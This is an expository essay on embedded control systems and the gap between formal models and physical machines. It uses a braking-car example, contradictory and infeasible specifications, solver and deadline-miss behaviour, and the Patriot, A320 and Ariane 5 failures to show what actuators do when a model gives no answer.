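# Embedded systems and their formal models: what the machine does when the model gives no answer

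## An embedded controller and the descriptions written about it

An embedded system is a computer built into a physical device or process, which it senses and controls. Most computers are embedded, though few people notice them. Lee and Seshia's *Introduction to Embedded Systems* lists the ones that run a car's engine, brakes, seatbelts and airbag, as well as those in microwave ovens, factory robots, traffic lights and chemical plants. Engineers call the physical thing under control the plant, whether it is a car, a tank of liquid or an aircraft. Sensors measure the plant, and actuators, such as brakes or valves, turn the computer's output into physical effects. The machine is the computer with its program, sensors and actuators, taken as one physical thing.

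Embedded systems date from the 1970s. Lee and Seshia argue that the real difficulty with them lies in their interaction with physical processes, although for most of their history engineers treated them as ordinary computers with small size and little memory. A brake controller that takes twice as long as usual may give a wrong answer, because the car has moved in the meantime, whereas the same delay in a word processor only annoys the user.

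Engineers can't test a brake controller in every situation it will meet, so they reason about a model, which is a partial mathematical description of the plant, the machine or both. They can prove things about the model, such as that the car always stops in time. But a model can be wrong, contradict itself or have no solution for the situation the car is in, and in each case the brakes are still at some pressure.

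### One turn of the control cycle

A car that brakes by itself for obstacles has a controller that repeats a short cycle many times a second. *Computer Control*, by Wittenmark, Åström and Årzén, describes the parts that carry out this cycle.

A sensor produces a voltage that depends on the distance to whatever is ahead. Each cycle starts when a clock triggers an analog-to-digital converter, which turns that voltage into a number. The converter typically has 12 to 16 bits, so it can distinguish 4,096 to 65,536 levels. The program computes a brake command from this number and whatever it has stored from earlier cycles. A second converter, usually a coarser one with 8 to 12 bits, turns the command into a physical quantity such as a voltage, and the actuator presses the brake pads accordingly.

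Then the computer waits for the next tick of the clock, or does other work. Meanwhile, the brake continues to respond to the output voltage, which a hold circuit in the output converter keeps constant. In standard converters, the voltage stays the same until the program orders a new conversion, regardless of whether the last number was sensible or another is coming.

If the cycle takes 50 milliseconds and the car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), the car moves one metre between measurements. The controller responds almost at once to an obstacle that appears just before a measurement, but it takes a full cycle to respond to one that appears just after. Braking changes the car's speed and its distance from the obstacle, which changes the next measurement, a loop that control engineers call feedback.

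### Five descriptions and one car

People write a great deal about such a system before it exists. In *A Reference Model for Requirements and Specifications* (2000), Carl Gunter, Elsa Gunter, Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave sorted this writing into five descriptions. For the braking car, they are roughly as follows.

- The facts about the world hold whether or not anyone builds the controller. A car at 20 m/s whose brakes can slow it by at most 8 m/s² needs 25 m to stop, and a parked lorry stays where it is.
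- The requirement is what people want to be true in the world once the machine is working: the car never hits the obstacle.
- The specification is what the machine must do at its boundary with the world. "When the measured distance falls to the stopping distance plus a margin, command full braking" is one. It mentions a reading and a command, and leaves out the lorry.
- The program is the code that should make the computer behave in that way.
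- The computing platform is the description of the processor, its arithmetic, its clock and its operating system that the programmer relies on.

Facts and requirements are easy to confuse. The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a course glossary drawn from a 1997 paper by Zave and Jackson, distinguishes them by grammatical mood. Facts are indicative and describe the environment as it would be without the machine or in spite of it, while requirements are optative and describe the environment as people would like it to be because of the machine. "The car stops within 25 m" could be a fact about brakes and tyres or a requirement for the finished product. An engineer who lists the requirement as a fact will then prove it by assuming it. Gunter and colleagues also gave formal conditions that the five descriptions must satisfy together, which rule out some mistakes of this kind.

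All five are text or formulas, and none of them can stop a car. This is less obvious for the program than for the requirement, because people often speak of a program as if it were a working part. Lee (2015), in *The Past, Present and Future of Cyber-Physical Systems*, counts even a C program as a model of an electrical machine that transforms stored charges. He also observes that electrical engineers call a differential equation "the system" and then say the system is stable, when they have shown only that the equation is. His general point, which he calls the Kopetz principle after the computer scientist Hermann Kopetz, is that any definitive statement about a system's stability, timing, reliability or safety is really a statement about a model of it. Lee and Seshia similarly write in their textbook that a model can be certain to give the same outputs for the same inputs, but that no one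 can assert this absolutely of a physical device.

The models are still useful, and Lee distinguishes two ways of using them. A scientist's model is meant to match the thing it describes, so if the two disagree, the model is wrong. An engineer often writes the model first and builds the thing to match it, so a disagreement means the thing was built badly. The five descriptions include both kinds of model. If the description of the world gives a stopping distance of 25 m and the car needs 28 m, the description needs correcting. If the processor adds two numbers wrongly, the processor is at fault rather than the program. A safety proof normally relies on both kinds, so when a crash happens that the proof ruled out, investigators can't tell from the crash alone whether to correct a model or repair the thing it describes.

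### Where the model leaves the device behind

Equations of motion use real numbers, but a computer stores only a limited number of digits. On 25 February 1991 a Patriot battery, a ground-based air defence system, failed to track an incoming Scud missile at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia, and the missile killed 28 American soldiers in their barracks. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), an inquiry by the audit office of the US Congress, traced the failure to the way the system handled time. The battery's clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers, and the program converted the count into seconds using 24-bit registers. One tenth has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form, so every tick came out short by about a ten-millionth of a second. After 100 hours of continuous running the shortfall was 0.3433 seconds, which shifted the area where the radar looked for the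 Scud by about 687 m.

Sampling in time also loses information. Lee and Seshia sample two pure tones, at 1 kHz and 9 kHz, 8,000 times a second. The samples are identical, so no program can tell from them which tone was sounding. The usual remedy is to filter out the high frequencies before the signal reaches the converter. Sampling can also undo a property proved for the continuous-time design. Wittenmark and colleagues took a controller for a disk-drive arm that was stable in continuous time and rewrote it as a sampled program. With a sampling period of 0.3 (in units set by the speed of the loop), the arm moved almost exactly as in the original design. At 1.4, the same control law made the loop unstable. Engineers can avoid this problem by modelling the whole loop only at the sampling instants. For linear plants, the model is exact at those instants, but it doesn't describe what the arm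 does between them.

Sensors and actuators have limits and delays that a simple model omits. Many controllers add up the past error and push harder as the sum grows. If a valve is already fully open, the sum keeps growing with no effect. Once the plant reaches its target, the accumulated sum drives it well past, and it has to stay past for a while before the sum runs down. Control engineers call this windup. Wittenmark and colleagues show it in a simulation of the disk arm, along with the cure, which is to stop the summing whenever the actuator is at its limit. Delay is harder to describe because the time between measurement and command can vary from one cycle to the next. It varies more when the program searches for its answer by repeated steps than when it evaluates a fixed formula.

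The hardware can also fail to do what the program describes. On 30 October 2025 an Airbus A320 cruising at 35,000 feet pitched nose-down for four or five seconds with no command from the crew, and 22 people had minor injuries. Airbus (2025) announced four weeks later that intense solar radiation may corrupt data critical to the flight controls, and about 6,000 aircraft needed a software or hardware change. The suspected mechanism is a single particle that flips one stored bit. Airbus inferred this after tests on a simulator with real aircraft parts ruled out the other scenarios it considered. SIDC's *Single Event Upset*, an article from a Belgian solar research centre, favours a cosmic ray over the Sun as the source, since no burst of solar particles was under way that day. The American investigation was still open in May, according to Daniels (2026) in *Are software upsets really a cosmic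 mystery?*. Daniels, who has written landing-gear software for airliners, adds that aircraft designers have long planned for flipped bits by running the same calculation in several channels and outvoting the odd one. He suspects, and calls it a guess, that a recent software release contained a function the other channels did not check. If he is right, both the particle and the design contributed to the dive.

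Finally, designers can leave conditions out of their model of the environment, as the Patriot also shows. Its designers expected it to face Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about Mach 2, and to operate for only a few hours in one place. In 1991 it ran for days at a time against missiles flying at about Mach 5. After one hour the clock error is 0.0034 seconds and the radar's search area is off by 7 m, which would hardly have mattered. The arithmetic had the same flaw in both settings, but it became lethal only when the system ran longer and faced faster missiles. Two weeks before the attack, Israeli data had shown a 20 percent shift in the search area after eight hours. Army officials thought this was unusual because they assumed other crews did not run their batteries that long. Restarting the system, which took 60 to 90 seconds, would have reset the clock to zero.

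An engineer can put some of these differences back into the model. Lee recommends proving that a controller stays stable when its parameters vary within reason, and adding safety margins. This works well for rounding and sampling periods, because the designer chose them and knows their size. It does not work as well for the environment, since a margin covers only the variations that somebody thought of. Adding detail does not always help either. In Lee's example of colliding rigid objects, a detailed model of deformation and sound waves has so many uncertain parameters that a much simpler one may predict just as well. Every model still leaves something out, and the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith built an argument on this, holding that actions, unlike models, are never partial.

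### The car at 30 metres and at 20

The braking car example shows the remainder with little mathematics. A car at speed *v* that slows at a constant rate *a* travels *v*²/(2*a*) before it stops. With *v* = 20 m/s and *a* = 8 m/s², that is 400/16, or 25 m. The model's only input is the brake, which can be set anywhere from off to full, so the car cannot steer. The obstacle is stationary.

If the sensor first detects the obstacle at 30 m, the car can meet the rule "never hit the obstacle", since full braking at once stops it with 5 m to spare. At 20 m/s the car travels those 5 m in a quarter of a second, so the sampling period, the computation and the build-up of brake pressure can together take no longer than that. The same 5 m can instead allow for a road with less grip. With no delay at all, the car still stops in 30 m as long as the tyres can deliver about 6.7 m/s². On a wet surface that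 gives only 5 m/s², it needs 40 m. The proof that the car stops in time is still valid, but it assumes more grip than this surface provides.

Now suppose a lorry backs out of a driveway and first comes into view 20 m ahead. The car needs 25 m to stop, so no braking command available in the model can meet the rule, even with perfect sensors, no delay and a dry road. With full braking, the car hits the lorry after about 1.4 seconds at roughly 9 m/s, with a fifth of its original kinetic energy. With half braking it hits at about 15.5 m/s, and with none at 20 m/s. All three commands break the rule equally, because it covers only whether the car hits the obstacle.

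So a program that searches for a command satisfying the rule will find none. The clock ticks every 50 milliseconds, at least twenty times before the impact, and the hold circuit keeps some voltage on the brake actuator throughout, but the rule doesn't determine what the brakes do during that time.

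## What a contradictory model proves

At 20 metres, the search for a brake command fails because the rule requires something the car can't do. A model can also have no answer for other reasons, which engineers discover in different ways.

A specification can contradict itself. Suppose one clause requires the machine to command full braking when an obstacle is closer than the stopping distance, and another forbids it to command more than half braking when a car is following closely. An engineer can find this contradiction by reading the specification, without knowing anything about brakes, but it is easy to miss because the clauses conflict only when both situations occur at once.

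A set of equations can have no solution, as when the lorry is 20 m away. Stopping in time would take a deceleration of 400/40, or 10 m/s², and the brakes can provide at most 8 m/s². The equation and the limit are both right, so the lack of a solution correctly shows that the car cannot stop in time. Engineers call such a control problem infeasible. The same equations have many solutions when the lorry is 30 m away, so infeasibility may appear only while the system is running.

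Finally, a specification can contradict the facts of the world. The instruction "when the sensor reports an obstacle at 20 m, slow the car at 10 m/s²" is coherent, but in fact the brakes slow the car by at most 8 m/s². An engineer has to compare the two to see that they can't both hold once a lorry appears at 20 m. Logicians call descriptions inconsistent when they cannot all be true together, so the term covers both this case and a specification that contradicts itself.

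### Why the proof still succeeds

The central proof about an embedded system shows that the facts of the world and the specification together imply the requirement. In logic, "if A then B" is false only when A is true and B is false, so if A can never be true, the implication holds whatever B is. A proof that succeeds only for this reason is called vacuous.

When the lorry comes into view at 20 m, the car slows at 10 m/s² according to the specification, so its deceleration is above 8 m/s². Adding an alternative to a true statement leaves it true, so either the deceleration is above 8 m/s² or the car stops in time. But the facts rule out a deceleration above 8 m/s², so the car stops in time.

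Every step is valid, and a proof checker would accept the proof. The same steps also prove that the car hits the lorry, with that conclusion in place of "the car stops in time". If an engineer can prove both a requirement and its opposite from the same assumptions, those assumptions contradict each other.

Few people would write a contradiction this plain, but in a long specification several clauses may combine to produce one. A program that checks only the implication gives the same result for a vacuous proof as for a useful one, so engineers have built separate checks for contradictions. These checks have found some in real requirements.

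### Three conditions instead of one

Gunter and colleagues sorted the writing about a system into five descriptions and required more than the implication. Here *m* stands for the quantities the machine can measure, *c* for those it controls, and *h* for everything in the world hidden from it, such as the grip of the road. W stands for the facts of the world, S for the specification and R for the requirement. The symbol ∀ means "for all", ∃ "there is", ∧ "and", and ⇒ "implies". In slightly simplified notation, the conditions are as follows.

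**Adequacy:** ∀ *h*, *m*, *c*: W ∧ S ⇒ R

In every situation that fits both the facts and the specification, the requirement holds. This is the implication that a contradiction makes trivial.

**Consistency:** ∃ *h*, *m*, *c*: W

At least one situation fits the facts, so the engineer has not described an impossible world.

**Relative consistency:** ∀ *m*: (∃ *h*, *c*: W) ⇒ [(∃ *c*: S) ∧ (∀ *c*: S ⇒ ∃ *h*: W)]

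For every measurement the world can produce, the specification allows at least one output, and the world can accept every output the specification allows.

Relative consistency requires W and S to fit together for each possible measurement. The braking specification fails this test at a reading of 20 m, where it allows only a deceleration of 10 m/s², which can't be achieved in the world. A test that required only one situation to fit both W and S would miss this contradiction, because both hold when the lorry is 30 m away.

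Because Gunter and colleagues' condition applies to "every output", it doesn't rely on the programmer to choose a possible output when the specification also allows an impossible one.

### A cold room and a missing minus sign

The conditions answered a gap in an earlier and influential scheme. Parnas and Madey (1995), in *Functional documents for computer systems*, described a control system with four groups of variables: the measured quantities *m*, the numbers *i* in the computer's input registers, the numbers *o* in its output registers, and the controlled quantities *c*. Engineers know the scheme as the four-variable model. Five relations connect the variables:

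- NAT contains the combinations of *m* and *c* that nature allows.
- REQ contains the combinations that people want.
- IN describes how the sensors turn *m* into *i*.
- SOF describes how the software turns *i* into *o*.
- OUT describes how the actuators turn *o* into *c*.

*Implementability of requirements in the four-variable model* (Patcas, Lawford and Maibaum, 2015) reports that engineers used the model from 1978 for the flight software of the US Navy's A-7 aircraft, and in the 1990s to redesign the shutdown software of the Darlington nuclear plant in Ontario.

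Parnas and Madey imposed two kinds of condition. The requirement must be feasible: it has to cover every measurement that nature allows and, for each one, permit at least one output that nature also allows. The software must then be acceptable:

∀ *m*, *i*, *o*, *c*: IN(*m*, *i*) ∧ SOF(*i*, *o*) ∧ OUT(*o*, *c*) ∧ NAT(*m*, *c*) ⇒ REQ(*m*, *c*)

Gunter and colleagues found a system that meets these conditions but can't exist. In their counterexample, nature makes the measured quantity *m* negative and the controlled quantity *c* positive, and the requirement is *c* = −*m*. The sensor and the actuator pass numbers unchanged, so the software has to flip the sign, but it copies its input.

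For example, suppose a heater warms a room that is always below its target temperature. Let *m* be the room's temperature minus the target, and let *c* be the heat supplied. At 5 degrees below the target, *m* is −5 and the heater should supply 5 units.

The requirement is feasible, since for every negative *m* the value −*m* is positive, which NAT allows. When *m* = −5, the sensor gives *i* = −5, the software *o* = −5 and the actuator *c* = −5. But NAT requires *c* to be positive, so the left side of the acceptability condition is false. The same happens for every other negative *m*. Since no values of the four variables make the left side true, the condition holds and the software counts as acceptable.

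Somebody could still build this device. In a room 5 degrees too cold, the number −5 would reach the output circuit, and the result would depend on the hardware. If the circuit cuts off negative values, the heater stays off. If an 8-bit converter treats the stored bits as an unsigned number, it reads −5 as 251 out of 255, and the heater runs almost at full power. If the heating element is a Peltier device, which moves heat in either direction depending on the current, it cools the room, and it cools harder as the room gets colder. The proof is the same for all three devices, and in each case the description of nature or of the actuator is false.

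Relative consistency catches the mistake. At *m* = −5 the software produces −5, and nature can't accept that output.

Parnas and Madey knew that their condition accepts any software when one of the relations on the left fails. They explained that software can't be expected to meet the requirement when a device such as a sensor has stopped working, and suggested writing additional, weaker requirements for such cases. That is sensible for a broken sensor, but in the heater example nothing has broken, and the software itself causes the conflict.

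Parnas and Madey's paper also contains a shorter version of the condition, which would have exposed the error. If every relation gives exactly one result, they write, the condition becomes REQ(*m*) = OUT(SOF(IN(*m*))) for every *m* that nature allows. For *m* = −5 the left side is 5 and the right side is −5, so the software fails. They present this as a rewriting of the longer condition, but the two are not equivalent. The longer one applies only when nature allows both the measurement and the output, so the wrong output is never compared with the requirement.

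Patcas and colleagues call the original conditions "angelic" because they work as intended only if every choice is a good one. One of their examples goes wrong without a sign error. An 8-bit converter turns voltages from 0 to 5 V into whole numbers, and the software doubles the number and stores the result in another 8 bits, which hold at most 255. Physical constraints keep the input at or below 2.49 V. At 2.49 V the converter should return 127, which doubles to 254 and fits. But the converter is accurate only to within 0.02 V, so it may return 128, which doubles to 256 and doesn't fit.

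In the model, this overflow has no output, so it adds nothing to the set of results that the condition checks, and the remaining results are correct. A real register always holds some value. In ordinary unsigned arithmetic, 256 wraps round to 0, so a system that should produce about 4.98 V produces 0 V. Patcas and colleagues strengthen the conditions so that the software must give a permitted result for every number the sensor might return. They call this approach "demonic" because it assumes that anything that can go wrong will.

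### Programs that nobody can write

The same contradiction has a different effect in the theory of programming. In *Guarded commands, non-determinacy and formal derivation of programs*, Dijkstra (1975) defined the weakest precondition, wp(program, condition), which describes all the starting states from which the program is guaranteed to finish with the condition true.

Let F be the condition that no state satisfies. Dijkstra's first law is

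wp(program, F) = F

No starting state guarantees that a program will finish in an impossible state. Dijkstra called this the Law of the Excluded Miracle.

Suppose the specification is "starting with the lorry at 20 m, finish with a deceleration command that is at least 10 and at most 8". The starting state is possible, but no final state satisfies the condition, so the condition is F. To meet the specification, a program would have to be guaranteed to reach F from that start. By Dijkstra's law, no program can guarantee this, so the specification is infeasible and no programmer can meet it.

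Some methods nevertheless allow such specifications. *Agile Specifications* quotes the computer scientist Carroll Morgan, who treats specifications as programs and accepts that not all of them can run. In his calculus, an engineer starts from a specification and replaces it step by step with something closer to code, proving that each version satisfies the one before. An impossible specification formally satisfies every other specification, just as a contradiction implies every requirement. An engineer who introduces one by accident can therefore continue the derivation without breaking a rule, and the problem appears only when the impossible part has to become code.

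A program can also reach a state for which it contains no instruction. Dijkstra's "if" statement consists of several commands, each with a condition called a guard, and it runs one whose guard is true. A brake program might have two such commands, one that leaves the brakes off if the obstacle is at least 30 m away and one that brakes fully if it is between 25 and 30 m away. At 20 m neither guard is true, so by Dijkstra's definition the program aborts. He considers a program's meaning defined only for starting states from which it is sure to finish properly, and writes that "for other initial states we don't care". This is a reasonable limit for a theory of programs, but it means the theory doesn't cover what the brakes do after the program aborts, which matters to the driver.

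### Runs that disappear from the model

The problem can be harder to see in a theory that includes physical motion. André Platzer, a computer scientist, developed a logic for hybrid programs, which combine program steps with differential equations describing movement. A hybrid program can test whether some condition is true. A run that passes the test continues, while the logic discards a run that fails, "as if those failed system execution attempts had never happened" (Platzer 2013, *Lecture Notes on Choice & Control*). Formally, the meaning of a program is a set of pairs, each with a starting state and a state the program can reach from it, and a failed test adds no pair to the set.

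This convention is useful for modeling choices. One of Platzer's robots can either test that the obstacle is more than 5 units away and then increase its acceleration, or brake without any test. When the obstacle is 4 units away, the test fails, so the logic discards the accelerating run and keeps the braking run. When both options are available, the model doesn't specify which one the robot takes, so one proof covers many different controllers.

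Without the option to brake, the program has no runs at 4 units, because its only remaining option fails its test. A safety statement in this logic claims something about every run, so "after every run, the robot has not hit the obstacle" is true. But the physical robot is still moving towards the obstacle at its previous speed.

The equations of motion can remove runs as well. Platzer attaches a domain constraint to each differential equation, and the motion continues only while the constraint is true. *Lecture Notes on Events & Delays* (Platzer, 2013) shows how this can go wrong with a ping-pong ball that must stay between heights 0 and 5. A paddle should hit the ball downwards when the ball is between 4 and 5. To ensure the controller doesn't miss this event, the modeller adds the constraint that the height is at most 5.

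The model is now provably safe, but only because it contains no motion above 5. The proof would still hold if the paddle never touched the ball. Platzer comments that "physics is unpleasantly non-negotiable". The constraint that the height is at least 0 describes a real floor, but the constraint that it is at most 5 describes what the modeller hopes the controller will achieve. An engineer makes the same mistake by listing the requirement among the facts.

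Platzer repairs the model by adding motion above 5, and this exposes a fault in the controller. At height 5, the paddle can strike the ball twice with no time passing in between. The first hit sends the ball down, and the second sends it back up and out of range. If the paddle strikes only a rising ball, the design becomes safe, and this time the proof depends on what the controller does.

Even this proof assumes that the controller always acts before the ball passes 5. Platzer's lecture slides on the same example, *Reactions & Delays*, note that nobody can implement the design, because a controller can't sense and compute all the time. If the controller ran on the braking car's 50-millisecond cycle, a ball rising faster than 20 m/s could travel the metre from height 4 to height 5 between two measurements.

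### A clock that cannot pass five

Timed automata are another common kind of model, in which each component has a set of states and one or more clocks. *How to stop time stopping* (Bowman, Gómez and Su, 2004) describes how a small mismatch between two components can stop time in the whole model. The first component must exchange a signal with the second within 5 time units, but the second can exchange it only after more than 5 units have passed. At exactly 5 units, the signal isn't possible yet, and the first component's deadline prevents time from advancing without it.

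Computer scientists call this a timelock. It differs from an ordinary deadlock, in which a component can take no further action but the clocks keep running. In these models, time passes for all components or for none, so one faulty pair also stops components that have nothing to do with the signal. Time can also fail to advance when the model has to perform infinitely many actions within a finite period.

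Suppose a model of the braking car contains such a mismatch, and time stops one second after the lorry appears. The impact would come after about 1.4 seconds, which the model never reaches, so a tool that searches all its reachable states finds no collision. In the journal version, *How to stop time stopping* (2006), Bowman and Gómez state that verifying most properties, including safety, is correct only for models without timelocks.

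No physical system can delete a run or stop time. A ball still moving upwards at height 5 goes on to 5.1, and the car reaches the lorry whether or not the model has a state for that event.

### An inverter connected to itself

The smallest example of a contradictory model is the equation *x* = not *x*, where *x* must be either true or false. It has no solution, because if *x* is true, the equation makes it false, and if *x* is false, the equation makes it true.

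A circuit with the equation *x* = not *x* is easy to build. An inverter is an electronic component that outputs a high voltage when its input is low and a low voltage when its input is high. Engineers treat high as true and low as false, so connecting an inverter's output to its own input gives this equation.

But voltage has more than two values. As an inverter's input voltage rises from zero to the supply voltage, its output falls smoothly from the supply voltage to zero. The wire from output to input forces the two to be equal, which happens at exactly one voltage. TU Delft's *Inverter* (2008), a set of lecture slides, identifies this voltage as the inverter's switching threshold. In a symmetric design it is half the supply voltage, according to NPTEL's *Operating Principles of MOS Transistors*. With a 5 V supply, a simple inverter connected to itself therefore settles at about 2.5 V,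 which counts as neither true nor false.

Three inverters in a ring have the same logical equation as a single inverter connected to itself, since three negations amount to one, but they behave differently. If the first wire goes high, the second goes low, the third goes high, and the first goes low again after three inverter delays. After three more delays, it returns to high. If each inverter takes one nanosecond, the wire completes a cycle every six nanoseconds for as long as the power is on. The ring also has a balanced state, with all three wires at the threshold, but each inverter amplifies any small disturbance, and the disturbance returns too late to cancel itself.

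These circuits have the same logical equation. Even the circuit diagram may not distinguish them, because some inverter chips use several stages for what the diagram shows as a single symbol, and such an inverter can oscillate when its output is connected to its input.

A circuit may not settle even if its equation has exactly one solution. Kiel University's *Synchronous Languages*, a set of lecture slides, includes a circuit for the equation *x* = (not *x*) or *x*, whose only solution is *x* = true. The signal takes two time steps to return through the inverter and four by the other path. If *x* starts at false, it becomes true for two steps, then false for two, and keeps alternating.

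## What sets the output when the model gives none

Every wire in a ring of inverters has some voltage, whether or not the ring's equation has a solution. The cable to a car's brakes also has some voltage even when the model doesn't specify one, as when the lorry comes into view at 20 m. Implementation details, such as a default value in a software library or a buffer that keeps old data, then determine the voltage.

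These details make a large difference to the crash. A car that starts at speed *v* and slows at a constant rate *a* has speed √(*v*² − 2*ad*) after a distance *d*. With the lorry 20 m away, the car hits it at about 8.9 m/s with full braking and 20 m/s with none. Braking at 3 m/s², as a driver might before a bend, gives about 16.7 m/s and leaves the car with 70 percent of its kinetic energy. All three designs break the rule "never hit the obstacle", so an engineer who tests only against that rule has no reason to prefer the one that brakes hardest.

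### What a solver returns

Many controllers find their output by solving an optimisation problem in every cycle. One common type, the safety filter, changes another controller's command only as much as needed to keep the system safe. *Explicit Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters and their Resource-Aware Computation* (Mestres, Mousavi and colleagues, 2025) lists cruise control, walking robots and small drones among the uses of safety filters.

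For the braking car, let *h* be the distance that would remain if the car braked fully from now on:

*h* = *d* − *v*²/16

At 20 m/s, *h* is 5 m when the lorry is 30 m away and −5 m when it is 20 m away. The filter lets *h* shrink, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero:

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −γ*h*

Here γ is a positive number that the engineer chooses. If the car slows at a rate *u*, then *h* changes at the rate *v*(*u*/8 − 1), and the constraint becomes

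*u* ≥ 8(1 − γ*h*/*v*)

With γ = 1 per second, the car has to slow at 6 m/s² or more when the lorry is 30 m away, which it can do. At 20 m it has to slow at 10 m/s² or more, but the brakes can provide only 8. Changing γ doesn't help, because the bound is above 8 whenever *h* is negative. The problem is infeasible, so the brake command depends on the solver software.

MathWorks' *Control Barrier Function* documents a filter for Simulink, a program for designing control systems. If the filter's solver reaches its iteration limit, 200 by default, the filter outputs the command it has reached so far. If the problem is infeasible, the output depends on the settings. Whenever the filter returns a negative status code, its commands are all zero, so the car doesn't brake and the impact is at 20 m/s. The status code has its own output, which is off by default. An engineer who leaves it off sees only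 the brake command and can't tell this zero from the normal command on an empty road. Simulink can turn the filter into C code, so the default can end up in a vehicle.

The effect of a zero command also depends on the actuator. If a spring applies the brakes and voltage releases them, a zero command brakes the car fully, and it hits the lorry at 8.9 m/s.

CVXGEN, a tool that generates solver code, handles this differently. On an infeasible problem, its solver runs for the maximum number of steps and then stops with the variable "converged" set to 0. The documentation describes this as "by design" and suggests replacing constraints with penalties to get a problem that always has a solution. The command variable still contains a number from the last step. If the calling code checks "converged", it can send something else to the brakes, and the engineer has to decide what. If it doesn't check,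 the number goes straight to the actuator. A value of 10 would do no harm, since the brakes would press as hard as they can. A value of 3 would look like a normal command but lead to an impact at 16.7 m/s.

Such a solver also takes longest when there is no solution, because it runs until it reaches its step limit. If the limit is 200 steps and each takes 0.3 milliseconds, it needs 60 milliseconds, which is longer than the car's 50-millisecond cycle. Mestres and colleagues cite late answers as one reason to keep solvers out of flight control. They derive a formula that replaces the solver in most cycles, but they assume the problem has a solution in every state they consider, so the formula doesn't cover the lorry at 20 m either.

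### When the answer is late

A control program misses its deadline if it hasn't finished when the next cycle starts. Industry often tolerates such misses. *Control-System Stability Under Consecutive Deadline Misses Constraints* (Maggio, Hamann and colleagues, 2020), a study with engineers from the car supplier Bosch, reports that many products aim for a processor load above 80 percent to save money. Their designers plan for average running times plus a margin instead of the worst case, so a temporary overload can make the program late several times in a row. *Stability and Performance Analysis of Control Systems* (Vreman, Cervin and Maggio, 2021) cites a survey of practitioners in which a significant share of systems had blackouts of more than ten cycles.

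While the program is late, the actuator's input can stay at its last value (a policy called "hold") or go to zero (called "zero"). Maggio and colleagues explain what each policy assumes. When a robot follows a path, the command is a correction, and zero assumes that the robot is moving as the model predicts and needs no correction. When a helicopter keeps its height in a wind, hold assumes that the wind is still blowing as before. Neither assumption suits a car when a lorry has just appeared. If the car was already slowing at 3 m/s² for a bend, hold keeps it slowing at that rate and zero releases the brakes.

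Schenato (2009), in *To zero or to hold control inputs with lossy links?*, compared the policies for commands that get lost on the way to the actuator. In his worked example, the plant's deviation *x* from its target grows by 20 percent per cycle unless the controller acts:

*x*(next) = 1.2*x* + *u*

Let ν be the probability that a command is lost. Under the zero policy, a lost command multiplies *x*² by 1.2², or 1.44. Even if every command that arrives brings *x* to 0, the average of *x*² changes by a factor of 1.44ν per cycle, so it shrinks only if ν is below 1/1.44, about 0.694. The hold policy has the same limit.

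Below the limit, the policies perform differently. With zero, the best command is *u* = −1.2*x*, which removes the deviation in one cycle. With hold, the same command can create a new deviation. Starting from *x* = 1, it brings *x* to 0, but if the next command is lost, the actuator applies −1.2 again and drives *x* to −1.2. The best command for hold is therefore smaller, *u* = −0.375*x* when half the commands are lost. At that loss rate, Schenato's formulas give an expected total squared deviation of about 3.6 for zero and 8.2 for hold.

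That comparison puts no penalty on control effort. When large commands are heavily penalized and packet loss is moderate, hold does better because it changes the command more smoothly. Schenato concludes that neither policy is better in general, and remarks that researchers seemed to use zero mainly because it simplified their equations.

Vreman and colleagues tested both policies on a Furuta pendulum, a rod that a rotating arm has to keep upright. They tried each policy both with killing the late job and with letting it finish. The controller ran every 10 milliseconds. In each of the 500 runs per combination, it missed 20 deadlines in a row and then met 480. The team measured a cost that combines squared errors with control effort. The table gives its peak as a multiple of the normal level.

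| Actuator input | Late job | Peak cost, simulated | Peak cost, real pendulum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | Killed | 37.9 | 33.8 |
| Hold | Finishes | 46.7 | 44.0 |
| Zero | Killed | 5.9 | 4.0 |
| Zero | Finishes | 6.6 | 3.7 |

Holding the last output does badly with an upright pendulum because a constant push drives it further over. When the output was set to zero, the real pendulum did better than the simulated one, probably because friction, which the model omits, kept it still. But when the team simulated 133 industrial processes, holding the last output led to much better recovery than setting it to zero. Those processes are stable, and the simulated disturbances drifted slowly, so setting the output to zero removed a correction the plant still needed. An engineer who relied on the pendulum results alone would choose the wrong policy for most of these plants.

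Tests with a few misses can also be misleading. In *A Controller Synthesis Framework for Weakly-Hard Control Systems*, Seidel, Maggio and Allgöwer (2026) ran a small Furuta pendulum on a 5-millisecond cycle, with at most 7 misses in any 10 cycles. The system killed late jobs and sent zero instead. They compared two existing controllers with similar settings in 100 two-minute runs each. When each permitted miss had a probability of one half, the controllers kept the pendulum upright 97 and 98 percent of the time. When every permitted miss occurred, the first kept it upright 96 percent of the time and the second only 18 percent. A controller they designed for this pattern of misses achieved 97 percent.

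More misses can sometimes improve control. In another test, with hold and at most 3 misses in 5, the weaker controller kept the pendulum upright just over 20 percent of the time when each permitted miss had a probability of one half, and just over 50 percent of the time when every permitted miss occurred.

Killing a late job can leave some of the controller's stored values already changed, and Maggio and colleagues consider it risky to undo those changes. If particular inputs made the job slow, the next job will probably be late too, because it starts from similar inputs. For example, if the car's computer kills a solver that is working on an infeasible problem, the next one starts 50 milliseconds later with the lorry 19 m away. Seidel and colleagues add that common operating systems don't kill late jobs unless an engineer programs them to. More often the job finishes late, and the actuator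 receives a command based on old measurements.

### Two units that shut down as specified

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket flew normally for about 37 seconds, then veered off its path, broke up and exploded. The Inquiry Board's *ARIANE 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to the calculation of a number the rocket no longer needed.

The rocket measured its orientation and motion with two inertial reference units that had identical hardware and software. One was active and the other was on standby. If the active unit failed, the on-board computer, which steered the engine nozzles, was to switch to the standby unit.

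Ariane 5's inertial reference units were almost the same as those on Ariane 4. Their software included a function that aligns the unit before launch and has no purpose after lift-off. On earlier Ariane models, it kept running so that the launch team could restart a countdown interrupted in its last seconds without waiting 45 minutes or more for a new alignment, which proved useful once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and didn't need this feature, but the engineers left it in, and the function ran for about the first 40 seconds of flight.

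This function calculated a value related to the rocket's horizontal velocity and converted it from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which can't exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4, so the value became too large. Engineers had identified seven variables that might cause such an error but left three unprotected, including this one, partly to keep the processor's load within a target of 80 percent. They believed that physical limits or a large safety margin would keep the three in range. The Board found no evidence that anyone had checked this belief against trajectory data, and the project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the units' specification.

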